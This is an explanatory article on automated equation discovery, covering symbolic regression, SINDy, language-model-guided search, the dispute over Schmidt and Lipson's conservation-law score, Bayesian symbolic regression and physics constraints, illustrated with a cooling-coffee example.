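# Spurious and physically implausible models from automated scientific discovery, and the role of human validation

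## How machines search for scientific models, and how the result can be wrong

Automated scientific discovery uses computer programs to do scientific work that people once did themselves, such as finding formulas in data, choosing the next experiment or, more recently, carrying out a whole project from first idea to written paper. One of its older branches is equation discovery, the search for a mathematical formula that relates measured quantities.

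The first program of this kind was BACON, which Patrick Langley described in 1977. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) retraces how it found Kepler's third law. Given each planet's distance D and orbital period P, BACON looked for a combination that stayed the same from planet to planet. It formed D/P, multiplied that by D to get D²/P, then multiplied the two terms to get D³/P², which was constant within a set tolerance. BACON needed tidy data in which only two quantities varied at a time. Its successors accept noisy data with more variables, and they try so many more formulas that some will fit the data for the wrong reason.

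A cooling cup of coffee is enough to show how the search works and how it fails. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation-discovery programs, use Newton's law of cooling as their opening example:

T(t) = R + (S − R)·e^(−kt)

T is the temperature after t minutes, S is the starting temperature, R is the room temperature, and k is the rate of cooling. For example, if coffee starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, with k = 0.05 per minute, the law becomes T = 20 + 70·e^(−0.05t).

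### Symbolic regression

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the algorithm finds the numbers that best fit the data. Symbolic regression, the main method of equation discovery, searches for both the form and the numbers.

Most programs store a formula as a tree. The leaves hold variables or numbers, each junction holds an operation, and the program calculates the value from the leaves upward (Aldeia, 2025, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*). The tree for the coffee law has eight nodes. A plus sign is at the top, and one branch is the number 20. The other branch multiplies 70 by an exponential, whose exponent is the product of −0.05 and t. Trees are useful because a program can replace one branch with another and still have a formula.

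Genetic programming, the most common way to search these trees, imitates biological evolution. The program creates a population of random trees and measures how well each one fits the data. It then draws a few at random and picks the best as a parent, a step called a tournament. Mutation changes one piece of the parent, such as turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign or t into e^t. Recombination, or crossover, swaps branches between two parents. The offspring replace some of the older trees, and the cycle repeats. Aldeia notes that specialists still disagree about how much crossover helps, since a random swap can easily produce a formula worse than both its parents.

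*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used program that by default runs 40 populations of 1,000 formulas and lets them exchange members from time to time. PySR removes the oldest formula in a population rather than the worst, which keeps the search from settling too early on one form. It also simplifies formulas only occasionally, because simplifying can remove useful intermediate steps. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero and would be deleted, but a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y, which may be needed to fit the data.

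The constants in a formula need separate treatment. Early genetic programs drew them at random and relied on selection to keep the good ones, which was slow and imprecise. PySR periodically passes its formulas to a standard optimisation routine that adjusts the constants to reduce the error. Without such a step, a formula with the right shape can easily lose. If the coffee law had −0.5 in place of −0.05, it would fit so badly that a straight line with better constants would win the tournament.

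Longer formulas can nearly always fit better, and a long enough one can pass through every reading, measurement noise included. Programs therefore weigh error against length. Kahlmeyer and colleagues write the usual goal as finding the formula h that minimises

(average error of h on the data) + λ·Ω(h)

where Ω(h) is the complexity of the formula and λ is the price of each unit of complexity. Description length, a score that adds the cost of stating the formula to the cost of stating the data given the formula, is one principled way to set that price. PySR leaves the decision to the user: it returns the most accurate formula it has found at each size. By default size means the number of nodes, but Cranmer lets users change the definition, because a function that looks commonplace to a particle physicist may look bizarre to someone who studies fluids. So even the preference for simple formulas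 involves a judgement about what counts as simple in a given field.

### Sparse regression for systems that change over time

Many laws state how fast something changes. For these, researchers often use SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced. The user writes down a library of candidate terms, and the program works out which few of them it needs. For the coffee, the library might hold a constant and the first three powers of temperature:

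dT/dt = a₀ + a₁T + a₂T² + a₃T³

The left-hand side is the rate at which the temperature changes. SINDy first finds the four coefficients by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. With noisy data, all four will be nonzero. The program then sets to zero every coefficient whose magnitude is below a chosen threshold, fits the remaining ones again, and repeats until the set of remaining terms stops changing. Newton's law in this form is dT/dt = 1 − 0.05T, so a successful run keeps the constant and linear terms and drops the square and the cube. The method relies on the assumption that only a few terms govern the system, which Brunton and colleagues say holds for many physical systems.

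Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, warn that a threshold set too low keeps surplus terms that fit the noise, while one set too high removes terms that describe real physics. In the coffee case, a threshold of 0.1 would remove the term −0.05T, although at 80 °C that term contributes −4 degrees a minute and the constant only +1. After the refit, only a constant would remain, and the model would predict that the coffee loses the same number of degrees every minute for ever. Li and colleagues advise users to rescale the terms first when their magnitudes differ widely, and Brunton and colleagues suggest using data kept out of the fit to help choose the threshold.

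Noise is another difficulty because instruments seldom measure a rate of change directly. The program has to compute it from successive readings, which magnifies errors. A ripple of height A and frequency ω in the readings becomes a ripple of height Aω in the rate. SINDy also cannot return a term that is missing from its library. Finally, some models that fit the data well are unstable, and their values grow without bound when an engineer simulates them forward in time.

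### Language models as a source of formulas

Genetic programming begins with random trees and no knowledge of the subject. In newer systems, a large language model trained on a great deal of scientific text proposes the formulas. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic loop. The prompt describes the problem and its variables in ordinary words and includes a few earlier attempts. The language model then writes a formula skeleton, a short Python function with placeholders for the numbers. The program discards functions that crash or run too long, fits the placeholders with a standard optimiser and scores the result by its error on the data. It stores functions that beat the previous best in their group and draws the next prompt's examples from this store, favouring accurate and short ones. This is still an evolutionary search, with the language model doing the mutating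 and recombining.

A language model given the words "temperature of a cooling object" would very likely propose an exponential immediately. That is useful, but it makes the method hard to test. LLM-SR reached low errors in fewer than 20 rounds on a standard collection of 120 physics formulas, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of recitation rather than discovery, so they built new problems with deliberately altered physics. A later benchmark, *LLM-SRBench* (2025), extended the idea to 239 tasks. The best score at the time was 31%, but stronger language models have since replaced the ones tested.

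Researchers have not settled how much of the work the language model should do. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) compares two roles. As a search controller, the language model picks the variables, the operations and a limit on size, and PySR does the searching. As an equation author, it writes the equation skeletons itself. Other systems let the model examine the data as it goes. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), one of them, SR-Scientist, came within the set tolerance on 63.6% of problems with one language model, but on only 35.7% without its data-analysis tool. The drops were smaller with two other language models. For the first model at least, remembered science accounted for only part of the success.

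### AI-scientist systems

In the methods described so far, a person supplies the question and the table of data. An AI-scientist system, which is software built on language models, takes over much of that work. It proposes hypotheses, runs analyses or experiments and writes up the results with little human input. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives the example of The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that generates an idea, writes and runs code to test it, analyses the output, drafts a manuscript and puts the draft through simulated peer review.

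King uses the term "AI scientist" more strictly. A language model that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify, because the system must also revise its hypotheses in light of results. His robot Adam did this in yeast genetics in the 2000s, using logic and laboratory robotics but no language model.

For reliability, the important change is who makes the small decisions. A researcher who uses PySR chooses which readings to leave out, how to divide the data for testing, and which of a dozen runs to report, and can be asked about those choices. An AI-scientist system may make them in the middle of a long run, and the finished formula does not show them.

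### Spurious and physically implausible models

A spurious model fits the data because of coincidence, a confounder or a flaw in the procedure, not because the relation holds. A confounder is an outside factor that produces the apparent link between two quantities. Procedural flaws include data leakage, in which test information reaches the model-building step and inflates the test score. Another is post-hoc selection, which means running many analyses and reporting only the best one without disclosing the rest.

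A physically implausible model contradicts something already known. Its units may not match, it may imply that energy is created from nothing, or it may give a negative value for a quantity that cannot be negative. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) mention "mathematically correct but physically meaningless expressions" and spurious correlations, and see knowledge of the field as a defence against both.

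A model can be spurious or physically implausible without being both. Suppose someone measures how fast twenty cups of coffee cool, and the glazed cups all happen to stand beside an open window. The search returns a formula with a higher cooling rate for glazed cups. The formula is physically plausible, since every predicted curve starts at the temperature of the coffee and levels off at that of the room, the units match, and an effect of glaze on cooling would violate no law of physics. But the model is spurious because the draught caused the faster cooling, and the difference will disappear when the cups change places.

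The formula T = 90 − 3t describes the temperature of a single cup of coffee over its first five minutes to within a degree. The relationship is not spurious. Coffee really does cool with time, so the formula will work about as well for the next cup under the same conditions. But by the same formula, the coffee would reach room temperature after 23 minutes, keep cooling, and fall below absolute zero after about two hours.

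These faults require different checks. Anyone who knows that coffee cannot cool below room temperature can reject the straight line just by reading it. To catch the fault in the glaze formula, someone has to swap the cups, or at least ask where they stood, because the fault isn't visible in the formula itself.

### Held-out data and extrapolation

In the ERBench example, Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted polynomials (sums of powers of t) to temperature readings from the first 35 minutes of cooling. They chose among them with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes each extra coefficient. The selected polynomial matched the readings closely up to minute 35 but then predicted temperatures below room temperature.

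Some failure of this sort was certain because every polynomial except a constant rises or falls without limit as t grows, so none of them can level off at 20 °C. In the illustrative coffee example, the fit gives little sign of this failure. The middle column shows the true temperatures, and the right-hand column shows those given by the cubic polynomial that best fits the first 35 minutes.

| Minutes | Newton's law (°C) | Best-fitting cubic (°C) |
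|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| 20 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| 35 | 32.2 | 32.0 |
| 50 | 25.7 | 20.7 |
| 60 | 23.5 | 8.1 |
| 70 | 22.1 | −13.0 |

The penalty for extra coefficients could not prevent this, because every candidate was a polynomial. The cubic needs at least 13 nodes by PySR's count and the true law needs only eight, so a search that can build exponentials can find a formula that is both shorter and more accurate. In the ERBench example, PySR did return a formula that was more accurate beyond minute 35.

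Researchers usually guard against this with held-out data, which are readings kept out of the search and used only to test its result. But if those readings are chosen at random from the same 35 minutes, the cubic passes easily, with errors of about 0.2 °C at most. It fails only when tested on later readings. Using a model outside the range of conditions it was fitted on is called extrapolation, and a random split of the data does not test it. Brunton and colleagues draw the same contrast between Kepler, whose ellipses described the orbits in his data, and Newton, whose laws also covered situations nobody had yet observed, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon.

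Kahlmeyer and colleagues grant that in engineering the aim is often accurate prediction within a known range. A café that serves its coffee within half an hour could safely use the cubic. Readings from outside the range do not always show which formula is correct. At x = 100, the formulas x² and x² + log x differ by less than 5 parts in 10,000, so a measurement error of a tenth of a percent hides the difference. ERBench therefore scores programs on whether they recover the hidden formula itself. PySR recovered about 29% of 1,000 hidden formulas, and no other program in the comparison recovered more than 5%.

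Even a program that finds the wrong formula most of the time returns one with a good score. Kahlmeyer and colleagues warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and they want users to treat each discovered equation as a hypothesis. Researchers disagree about how to check these equations. Some hold that good data and a strict preference for short formulas will identify the right one. Others would build known science into the search as prior constraints, rules that every candidate model must satisfy. Many who work on autonomous systems rely on automated verifiers, which are programs or experiments that can show a proposed result to be wrong. Still others insist on human validation, in which people who know the field examine a model, and order new experiments if necessary, before anyone accepts or uses it.

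## The case for letting data and simplicity choose the equation

Experts' expectations can keep them from looking in the right place. Many biologists, for instance, believed that a cell divides once it exceeds a certain size. The biophysicist Xavier Trepat suspected that other factors mattered too. His group had recorded the shapes of cells, the forces on them and a dozen other characteristics, but testing every way these might combine would have taken a lifetime. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes how Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo fed the measurements to their own symbolic regression program, the Bayesian machine scientist, in 2017. Within minutes it returned a short formula based on the cell's size multiplied by how hard its neighbours squeeze it. The formula was ten times more accurate at predicting when a cell would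 divide than one that used only size or any other single characteristic.

The program had human help, since the squeeze could appear in the formula only because Trepat's group had measured it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo doubted that reviewers would accept an answer from an unpublished algorithm, so they tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand and reported that analysis in 2018 instead. They had designed the analysis to recover the same answer, so it adds little independent support. Quanta calls the result a cause of cell division, but accurate prediction alone can't establish that, because crowding may accompany whatever triggers the division. Still, the program found a pattern that Trepat says his group had missed.

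Simplicity also counts in a formula's favor. There are far fewer short formulas than long ones, so a short formula is less likely to fit a set of readings by luck. If it also predicts readings that weren't used in the search, luck becomes a poor explanation. Experience also supports preferring simple formulas. Miles Cranmer, who wrote PySR, told Quanta that the equations on any physics exam's cheat sheet are extremely simple and perform extremely well. His group's program also recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of planetary positions, though with some physics built in. On this view, a rule that rejects odd-looking formulas is dangerous, because a real discovery may look odd too.

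### Conservation laws from a swinging pendulum

Schmidt and Lipson (2009) made the boldest claim for this approach in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They reported that their program, later known as Eureqa, had discovered laws of energy and momentum "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

Schmidt and Lipson were looking for conservation laws, formulas whose value stays the same while a system moves, such as the total energy of a frictionless pendulum. BACON had also looked for constants, but a program that tries millions of formulas will find constants that mean nothing. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every x. In a follow-up chapter, *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations* (2010), they describe how hard it was to keep such formulas out. When they rejected everything that simplified to zero, the search returned better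 disguised versions of zero, such as (x − 1) − (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1). When they required a formula to be nonzero away from the data, it returned formulas like 1/(1 + x²), which is tiny for most values of x.

Their solution was to test whether a formula predicts how the variables change relative to one another. Take a point moving around a circle of radius 5, for which f = x² + y² is constant. As the point passes x = 3, y = 4, the readings show x changing by −4 for every 3 that y changes, a ratio of −4/3. Calculus gives the same ratio from the formula:

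dx/dy = −(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x) = −8/6 = −4/3

Here ∂f/∂y is the rate at which f changes when only y changes. For sin²x + cos²x both rates are zero, so the formula predicts no ratio and fails the test. The score is minus the average of ln(1 + |measured ratio − predicted ratio|), so a perfect formula scores zero. With this score, the program found the equation of a circle in 20 out of 20 trials, each in under a minute. The earlier methods failed in 20 trials of an hour each.

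Schmidt and Lipson then used motion-tracking cameras to record real devices, including gliders on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another and the motion can be chaotic. The program could combine the variables using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. For each device it returned about ten formulas of different sizes, along with their accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy tended to jump at a certain size and barely improve after that. For the double pendulum, the formula at the jump was

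k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄cos θ₁ − k₅cos θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the arms, ω₁ and ω₂ are their angular velocities, and the k's are constants. This is the pendulum's total energy. The search took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, or 7 to 8 hours when it started with terms from simpler systems. In every experiment they ran, the formula at the jump was an exact law already known from theory.

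They also worked out what the constants meant. They simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and lengths, refitted the k's for each, and searched for formulas linking them to the masses and lengths. One number, 19.6, stayed the same throughout. It is twice the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared.

### A score that every formula passes

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, examined the score itself. They did not dispute the two-variable version, which works as in the circle example. Their proof concerns the version that the online supplement to *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* gives for larger systems, such as the double pendulum.

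In a larger system a change in one variable usually comes with changes in others, and the published score tries to allow for that. Pick two variables x and y. Let r be the ratio dx/dy measured from the data, and write a for ∂f/∂x and b for ∂f/∂y. The supplement replaces b with b + a·r, to include the change in x that accompanies a change in y, and replaces a with a + b/r for the same reason. It then divides one by the other to get the formula's predicted ratio. Multiplying the top and bottom by r gives

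(b + a·r)/(a + b/r) = r·(b + a·r)/(a·r + b) = r

The prediction no longer depends on the formula. Suppose the measured ratio is 2. The meaningless formula x + y has a = b = 1, so it predicts 3/1.5 = 2. The equally meaningless 5x + y predicts 11/5.5 = 2. Each formula returns the measured ratio it was supposed to predict, and so gets a perfect score.

In their supplement, Schmidt and Lipson do this calculation for the energy of the double pendulum, find that the predicted ratio equals the measured one, and treat the match as confirmation. Hillar and Sommer point out that any other formula would have matched too. They also computed the score on Schmidt and Lipson's own recordings of a mass on a spring and found that it stayed flat as they varied the coefficients of the candidate formula.

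An evolutionary search cannot select among formulas that all get the same score. Since the program did find the energy formula, it presumably used some other score. The supplement mentions variations with changed signs, but flipping a sign in the printed score still leaves the predicted ratio the same for every formula. The supplement also allows other choices of which variables depend on each other, so it remains unclear what the program computed. Hillar and Sommer's best guess is that it compared r with the plain ratio b/a, with either a plus or a minus sign between them.

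Their second argument is that this corrected score already contains physics. Let x be a position and v its velocity. With a plus sign, a formula scores perfectly when

v·(∂f/∂x) + (dv/dt)·(∂f/∂v) = 0

Hamilton's equations, a restatement of Newton's mechanics, describe motion in terms of the total energy E. For a unit mass they are ∂E/∂x = −dv/dt and ∂E/∂v = v. Substituting E for f makes the two terms cancel, so the energy always satisfies the condition. With a minus sign, the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy, satisfies it instead, and the condition reduces to Newton's second law, mass times acceleration equals force. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the claim to have used no knowledge of physics "appears to be false".

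The plus-sign argument is weak for a system with a single position and velocity. There the condition only means that f doesn't change over time, which anyone looking for a conserved quantity could write down without knowing any mechanics. The argument is stronger for the double pendulum. Conservation of energy requires the contributions of the two arms to add up to zero, while the corrected score requires the contributions of a single position and velocity to add up to zero on their own. That stricter condition follows from Hamilton's equations, given suitable variables, but not from conservation alone. The minus sign is even harder to defend as neutral, because the Lagrangian generally does change during the motion. Schmidt and Lipson allowed either sign because they wanted to match the line traced by the data regardless of its direction.

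Simplicity also helped select the equation. If E satisfies the plus-sign condition, so does any smooth function of it, such as E² or e^E. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the program returned E itself because it limited the size of its formulas.

Hillar and Sommer wrote a first version of their comment, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, in 2009. *Science* rejected the comment, and a bibliography of genetic programming lists a rebuttal by Schmidt, also from 2009. The 2010 chapter by Schmidt and Lipson describes the score as a ratio of partial derivatives, which is close to what Hillar and Sommer thought the program had used. In that chapter, all 20 runs on a simulated pendulum with a springy arm produced the correct energy formula. The method can therefore work, but the proof undermines the published explanation of why it works, and with it the claim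 that the program was given no physics.

### Choices outside the score

The search would have relied on assumptions even with a neutral score. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledge that the choice of variables partly determines which kind of law the program finds. Given only a pendulum's position, it returned the equation of a circle. When they added velocities, it returned energy laws, and when they also added accelerations, it returned Newton's second law.

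The results also depended on the recordings and operations the program had to work with. Using only recordings of fast, chaotic swings, it found conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly right when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters. Using slow swings, it found formulas that hold only for small angles. It found the exact energy law when Schmidt and Lipson combined both kinds of recording. When they removed sine and cosine from the list of operations, the program described the ordinary pendulum with the polynomial ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴, which works for moderate swings but goes wrong for large ones, much as the cubic did for the coffee.

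Finally, they chose one formula from each list by hand. Lipson later told Communications of the ACM that an expert still has to look at the equations "and decide whether they're actually useful".

"Without prior knowledge" is true only in the narrow sense that nobody typed in an equation of motion. People who understood pendulums chose the variables, the operations and the range of motion. The case is easier to defend if its proponents accept that every search needs assumptions and try to state them openly.

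### The Bayesian machine scientist

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo used Eureqa in their research before they wrote a replacement. According to Quanta, the program impressed them, but a slight change to the data could produce a completely different formula. They blamed the arbitrary choices these programs rely on, such as how to measure simplicity and how much accuracy to give up for it.

In *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), they start instead from a question about probability: given the data D, how likely is it that formula m produced them? Bayes' theorem combines how plausible the formula was beforehand with how well it accounts for the data. The result, called the posterior probability, is

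p(m | D) = e^(−H(m))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all formulas add up to 1, and H(m) is the description length. The most probable formula is therefore the one with the shortest description length. A good approximation is

H(m) ≈ B(m)/2 − ln p(m)

B(m) is the Bayesian information criterion, the score used to choose among polynomials in the coffee example. For N readings and a formula with k constants,

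B(m) = −2 ln p(D | m, best constants) + (k + 1) ln N

The first part of B measures fit. If the noise is normally distributed, half of this part equals (N/2)·ln(mean squared error), plus a number that is the same for every formula. The second part is a penalty for each constant, plus one more for the unknown size of the noise. The penalty comes from averaging over all the values the constants might have, so, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo stress, it isn't a subjective choice. A formula with many constants may fit very well at one setting and badly at nearly all the others, and the average includes them all.

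The remaining term, −ln p(m), is a penalty on the formula itself. The team set the prior probability p(m) by counting how often each operation appears in the equations in Wikipedia. A rare operation such as a hyperbolic cosine therefore adds more to the penalty than a common one such as addition.

Description length can also be seen as a measure of compression. If 1,000 points lie on a straight line, two numbers can reproduce them all, whereas scattered points must be listed one by one.

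Suppose two formulas are candidates for describing 100 temperature readings of cooling coffee. One is Newton's law of cooling, with three constants. The other has extra terms, six constants, and a 12% lower mean squared error. The prior penalties here are made up for illustration.

| | Newton's law | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Fit: (N/2)·ln(error) | −69.3 | −75.7 |
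| Constants: ((k + 1)/2)·ln N | 9.2 | 16.1 |
| Prior cost: −ln p(m) | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| Description length | −50.1 | −41.6 |

The totals are negative because the table leaves out a number that both formulas share. The longer formula scores 6.4 better on fit but 14.9 worse on its constants and operations, so its total is 8.5 worse. That makes Newton's law about 5,000 times as probable as the longer formula.

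With 1,000 readings and the same two errors, the longer formula would score much better. The fit term grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the penalty for constants grows only with the logarithm of that number and the prior penalty stays fixed. This is reasonable because, if the extra terms only fit noise, their advantage would shrink as readings accumulated. An advantage that lasts through ten times as much data probably reflects something real, although the cause could be a faulty thermometer.

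Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared their Bayesian program with PySR on artificial data. When the data came from a straight line, both programs found it at low noise. At high noise, PySR returned needlessly complicated formulas, while the Bayesian program sometimes returned one that was too simple, though this made little difference to the predictions. In a second test, the data were just the constant 31 plus noise. The Bayesian program returned a constant in all 12 combinations of noise level and sample size. PySR never did, because its default rule picks the formula that improves most sharply on the accuracy of simpler ones, and the simplest formula on its list has nothing simpler to improve on. Both problems were very easy, and the makers of one of the programs chose them. The default rule is also partly at fault, since a user who reads PySR's whole list can still choose the constant.

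The Bayesian method has a more general mathematical guarantee. As readings accumulate, the probability of selecting the true formula approaches 1, provided that the prior doesn't rule it out. But the proof assumes that the data come from a formula in the supplied variables, plus bell-curve noise. The glazed coffee cups by the open window break that assumption if the table has a column for glaze and none for draughts. A term for glaze then shortens the description, so the program keeps it. More readings from the same cups in the same places would only increase the probability the program assigns to a formula with that term.

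Guimerà told Quanta that "there is no arbitrariness" in comparing formulas by compression. The 2025 paper, however, grants that the choice of prior is in a sense arbitrary, but argues that it is at least explicit, so others can examine and replace it. The prior is based on Wikipedia's equations, which are a record of what people have found useful so far. This makes it a mild form of background knowledge, and other researchers could build much more into theirs.

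### Many formulas instead of one

Even the most probable formula may be more likely wrong than right, as when its posterior probability is 0.4 and two rivals have 0.35 and 0.25. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo therefore prefer to average the predictions of an ensemble, a collection of formulas drawn at random in proportion to their posterior probabilities. They compare relying on the single best formula to predicting how a material behaves from its lowest-energy state alone.

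An ensemble also gives some warning when a prediction is unreliable. Suppose the three formulas for the coffee all predict about 46 °C at minute 20, but predict 24, 23 and 8 °C at minute 60. Someone using only the first formula would report 24 °C and see no reason to doubt it. The spread shows that the readings don't determine the temperature that late.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say that such disagreement is the norm in real data. To their dismay, their own program sometimes returned several equally good formulas for the same data. They later showed that above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone.

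This weakens the original promise of a short formula that people can read and believe. An engineer who needs a temperature can average fifty formulas, but a biologist who wants to know why cells divide still has to choose among fifty explanations. One remedy is to take measurements where the formulas disagree. Lipson and his colleagues did something similar with a model of how yeast breaks down sugar, ranking candidate equations partly on the points where they differed. Lipson told Communications of the ACM that the most efficient experiment to run is the one on which two theories disagree most.

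That would determine the coffee's temperature at minute 60, but it would not help with the glazed cups, where every formula in the ensemble may give the same wrong explanation.

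## The case for building known science into the search

The prior in the Bayesian machine scientist does not depend on what a formula describes, so it can favour one that predicts coffee will cool below room temperature. Many researchers prefer to write such knowledge as constraints that the program enforces during the search.

Supporters argue that most wrong formulas contradict something already known. A program that combines symbols blindly will add metres to seconds, or predict a negative amount of gas, far more often than it will find a plausible law. A program that checks for such errors can reject these formulas without new data or an expert's time. Constraints also apply where there are no readings. Held-out temperatures from the first 35 minutes could not show that the coffee cubic was wrong, but the fact that coffee never gets colder than the room rules it out. In *Evolving Scientific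 Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) compare a known law to infinitely many data points, all of which count against the formulas that break it. They add that these points cannot help in choosing among the formulas that obey it.

### Matching units

The simplest constraint is that both sides of an equation, and any two terms added together, must have the same units. Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023) give a small example in *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, where the target is a formula for a velocity. The formula may use addition, division, cosine, a known velocity v₀, a length x and a time t. They count 268 candidates when formulas are limited to five symbols, and only six of these have the units of a velocity.

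PhySO, a program that searches for formulas, writes only those whose units are consistent. A neural network builds each formula one symbol at a time, and the program works out which units the next symbol must have. After "v₀ +", where v₀ is a velocity, the next term must also be a velocity. If that term is a fraction with a distance x on top, the bottom must be a time. Checking units after the search would be simpler, but most of the computing would go into formulas that fail. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are about 10⁴¹ possible formulas 35 symbols long. On 120 textbook physics equations, PhySO did better than 17 other programs when the data contained more than 0.1% noise.

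Checking units rules out fewer formulas when the constants can have units. For example, the formula T = 90 − 3t for the temperature of cooling coffee passes the check if the 3 means three degrees per minute, even though it eventually gives temperatures below absolute zero.

### Sign and monotonicity

Other constraints concern the shape of the curve. A quantity may have to stay positive, never fall, or never rise. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) checks such rules with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

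The coffee cubic shows what this involves. In degrees per minute, its rate of change is roughly

−3.39 + 0.144t − 0.0019t²

A natural rule is that the coffee never warms up, so this rate must never be positive. For the first 70 minutes, the second term lies between 0 and 10.1 and the third between −9.3 and 0. Adding these ranges to the first term puts the rate between −12.7 and +6.7, so the program cannot confirm that the cubic obeys the rule. The cubic does obey it, because the true rate stays below −0.6 throughout. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it adds the highest values of the two terms even though they occur at different times. Splitting the 70 minutes into short pieces would reduce the overestimate.

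The cubic is wrong, but this rule doesn't exclude it. A rule that the coffee can't be colder than the room excludes it, but only if the user applies that rule beyond minute 35, because the cubic obeys it until then.

Kronberger and colleagues tested two constrained methods on 19 artificial problems and four real ones. Both found models that met the constraints, and the unmodified versions did not. The constrained method that fits polynomials had the lowest test error, but its formulas were much longer, so meeting the constraints did not make the models simple.

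### Limiting behaviour

Theory often determines how a system behaves at an extreme even when it doesn't determine the behavior in between. In *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System*, Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023) studied adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a surface. The aim is to find a formula for the loading, which is the amount of gas on the surface, at each pressure p. A standard formula is Langmuir's, c₁p/(c₂ + p).

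They imposed three constraints: the loading must be zero at zero pressure, its slope there must be finite, and it must never fall as the pressure rises. When PySR searched Langmuir's nitrogen data without these constraints, only 2.2% of the formulas it generated met the first and 33% met the second. The figures for the Bayesian machine scientist were 37% and 67%. This is good evidence that most wrong formulas violate known science, at least in a field with such clear limits.

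Rejecting every formula that violated a constraint turned out to be a mistake, because a search often has to pass through bad formulas to reach good ones. For example, c₁/(c₂ + p) is one small change away from Langmuir's formula but gives a positive loading at zero pressure. Fox and colleagues therefore used soft constraints, which in PySR multiplied a formula's error by a penalty for each violation. PySR found Langmuir's formula in the nitrogen data with the penalties but not without them. The checks made the search take about ten times as much computation.

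The checker can also be wrong. The algebra software's built-in test for a rising curve rejected x³ because that curve is flat at zero, so Fox and colleagues had to write their own test.

### Deriving a formula from background theory

A formula may satisfy every rule about its shape and still have no connection with the theory of the subject, so a stricter test is whether it follows from that theory. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) uses symbolic regression to find candidate formulas, then passes them to an automated theorem prover, a program that tries to deduce a statement from a set of axioms.

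For adsorption, they supplied Langmuir's five assumptions, which reduce to two equations. Let S₀ be the number of sites on the surface, S the number of empty sites, q the number of occupied ones, and K a constant for how strongly the gas sticks. Every site is either empty or occupied, and at equilibrium molecules arrive as fast as they leave:

S₀ − S − q = 0

KpS − q = 0

Multiplying the first equation by Kp and adding the second cancels the terms with S. This leaves KpS₀ − Kpq − q = 0, which gives Langmuir's formula, q = S₀Kp/(1 + Kp).

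On Langmuir's methane data, symbolic regression returned two short candidates:

| | Formula | Relative error | Shape constraints met | Follows from the axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p) | 0.063 | 2 of 5 | Not proved |
| f₂ | p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) | 0.180 | 5 of 5 | Yes |

A search guided by error alone would select f₁, which fits almost three times as well. But f₁ predicts a negative amount of gas at pressures below about 0.41, and the prediction falls towards minus infinity as the pressure approaches zero. The prover showed that f₂ has Langmuir's form.

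Theory can also reveal errors that the available data cannot. For the planets of the solar system, the program found that the orbital period is √(0.1319d³), where d is the distance from the sun. The formula is accurate to within 0.7% but leaves out mass. Every planet in the data orbits the same star, so testing the formula on a held-out planet would not have exposed the omission. Cornelio and colleagues widened the range of each variable tenfold and compared the formula with the one implied by Newton's mechanics. The error appeared as soon as the masses grew.

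The prover also has limits. On a second adsorption dataset, it ran out of time on two formulas that were equivalent to a correct law. Few scientific theories are written in a form that a prover can read.

AI Hilbert, the system built by Cory-Wright and colleagues, uses theory during the search instead of afterwards. It treats each axiom as a polynomial that equals zero, as in the two equations above. If several polynomials are zero, so is any sum of their multiples. The program looks for a law q = 0 that minimises

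(total error of q on the data) + λ·(distance from q to the nearest sum of multiples of the axioms)

where λ sets how much the theory counts against the data. When the distance is zero, the multipliers are a proof that the law follows from the axioms, just as Kp and 1 were for Langmuir's formula.

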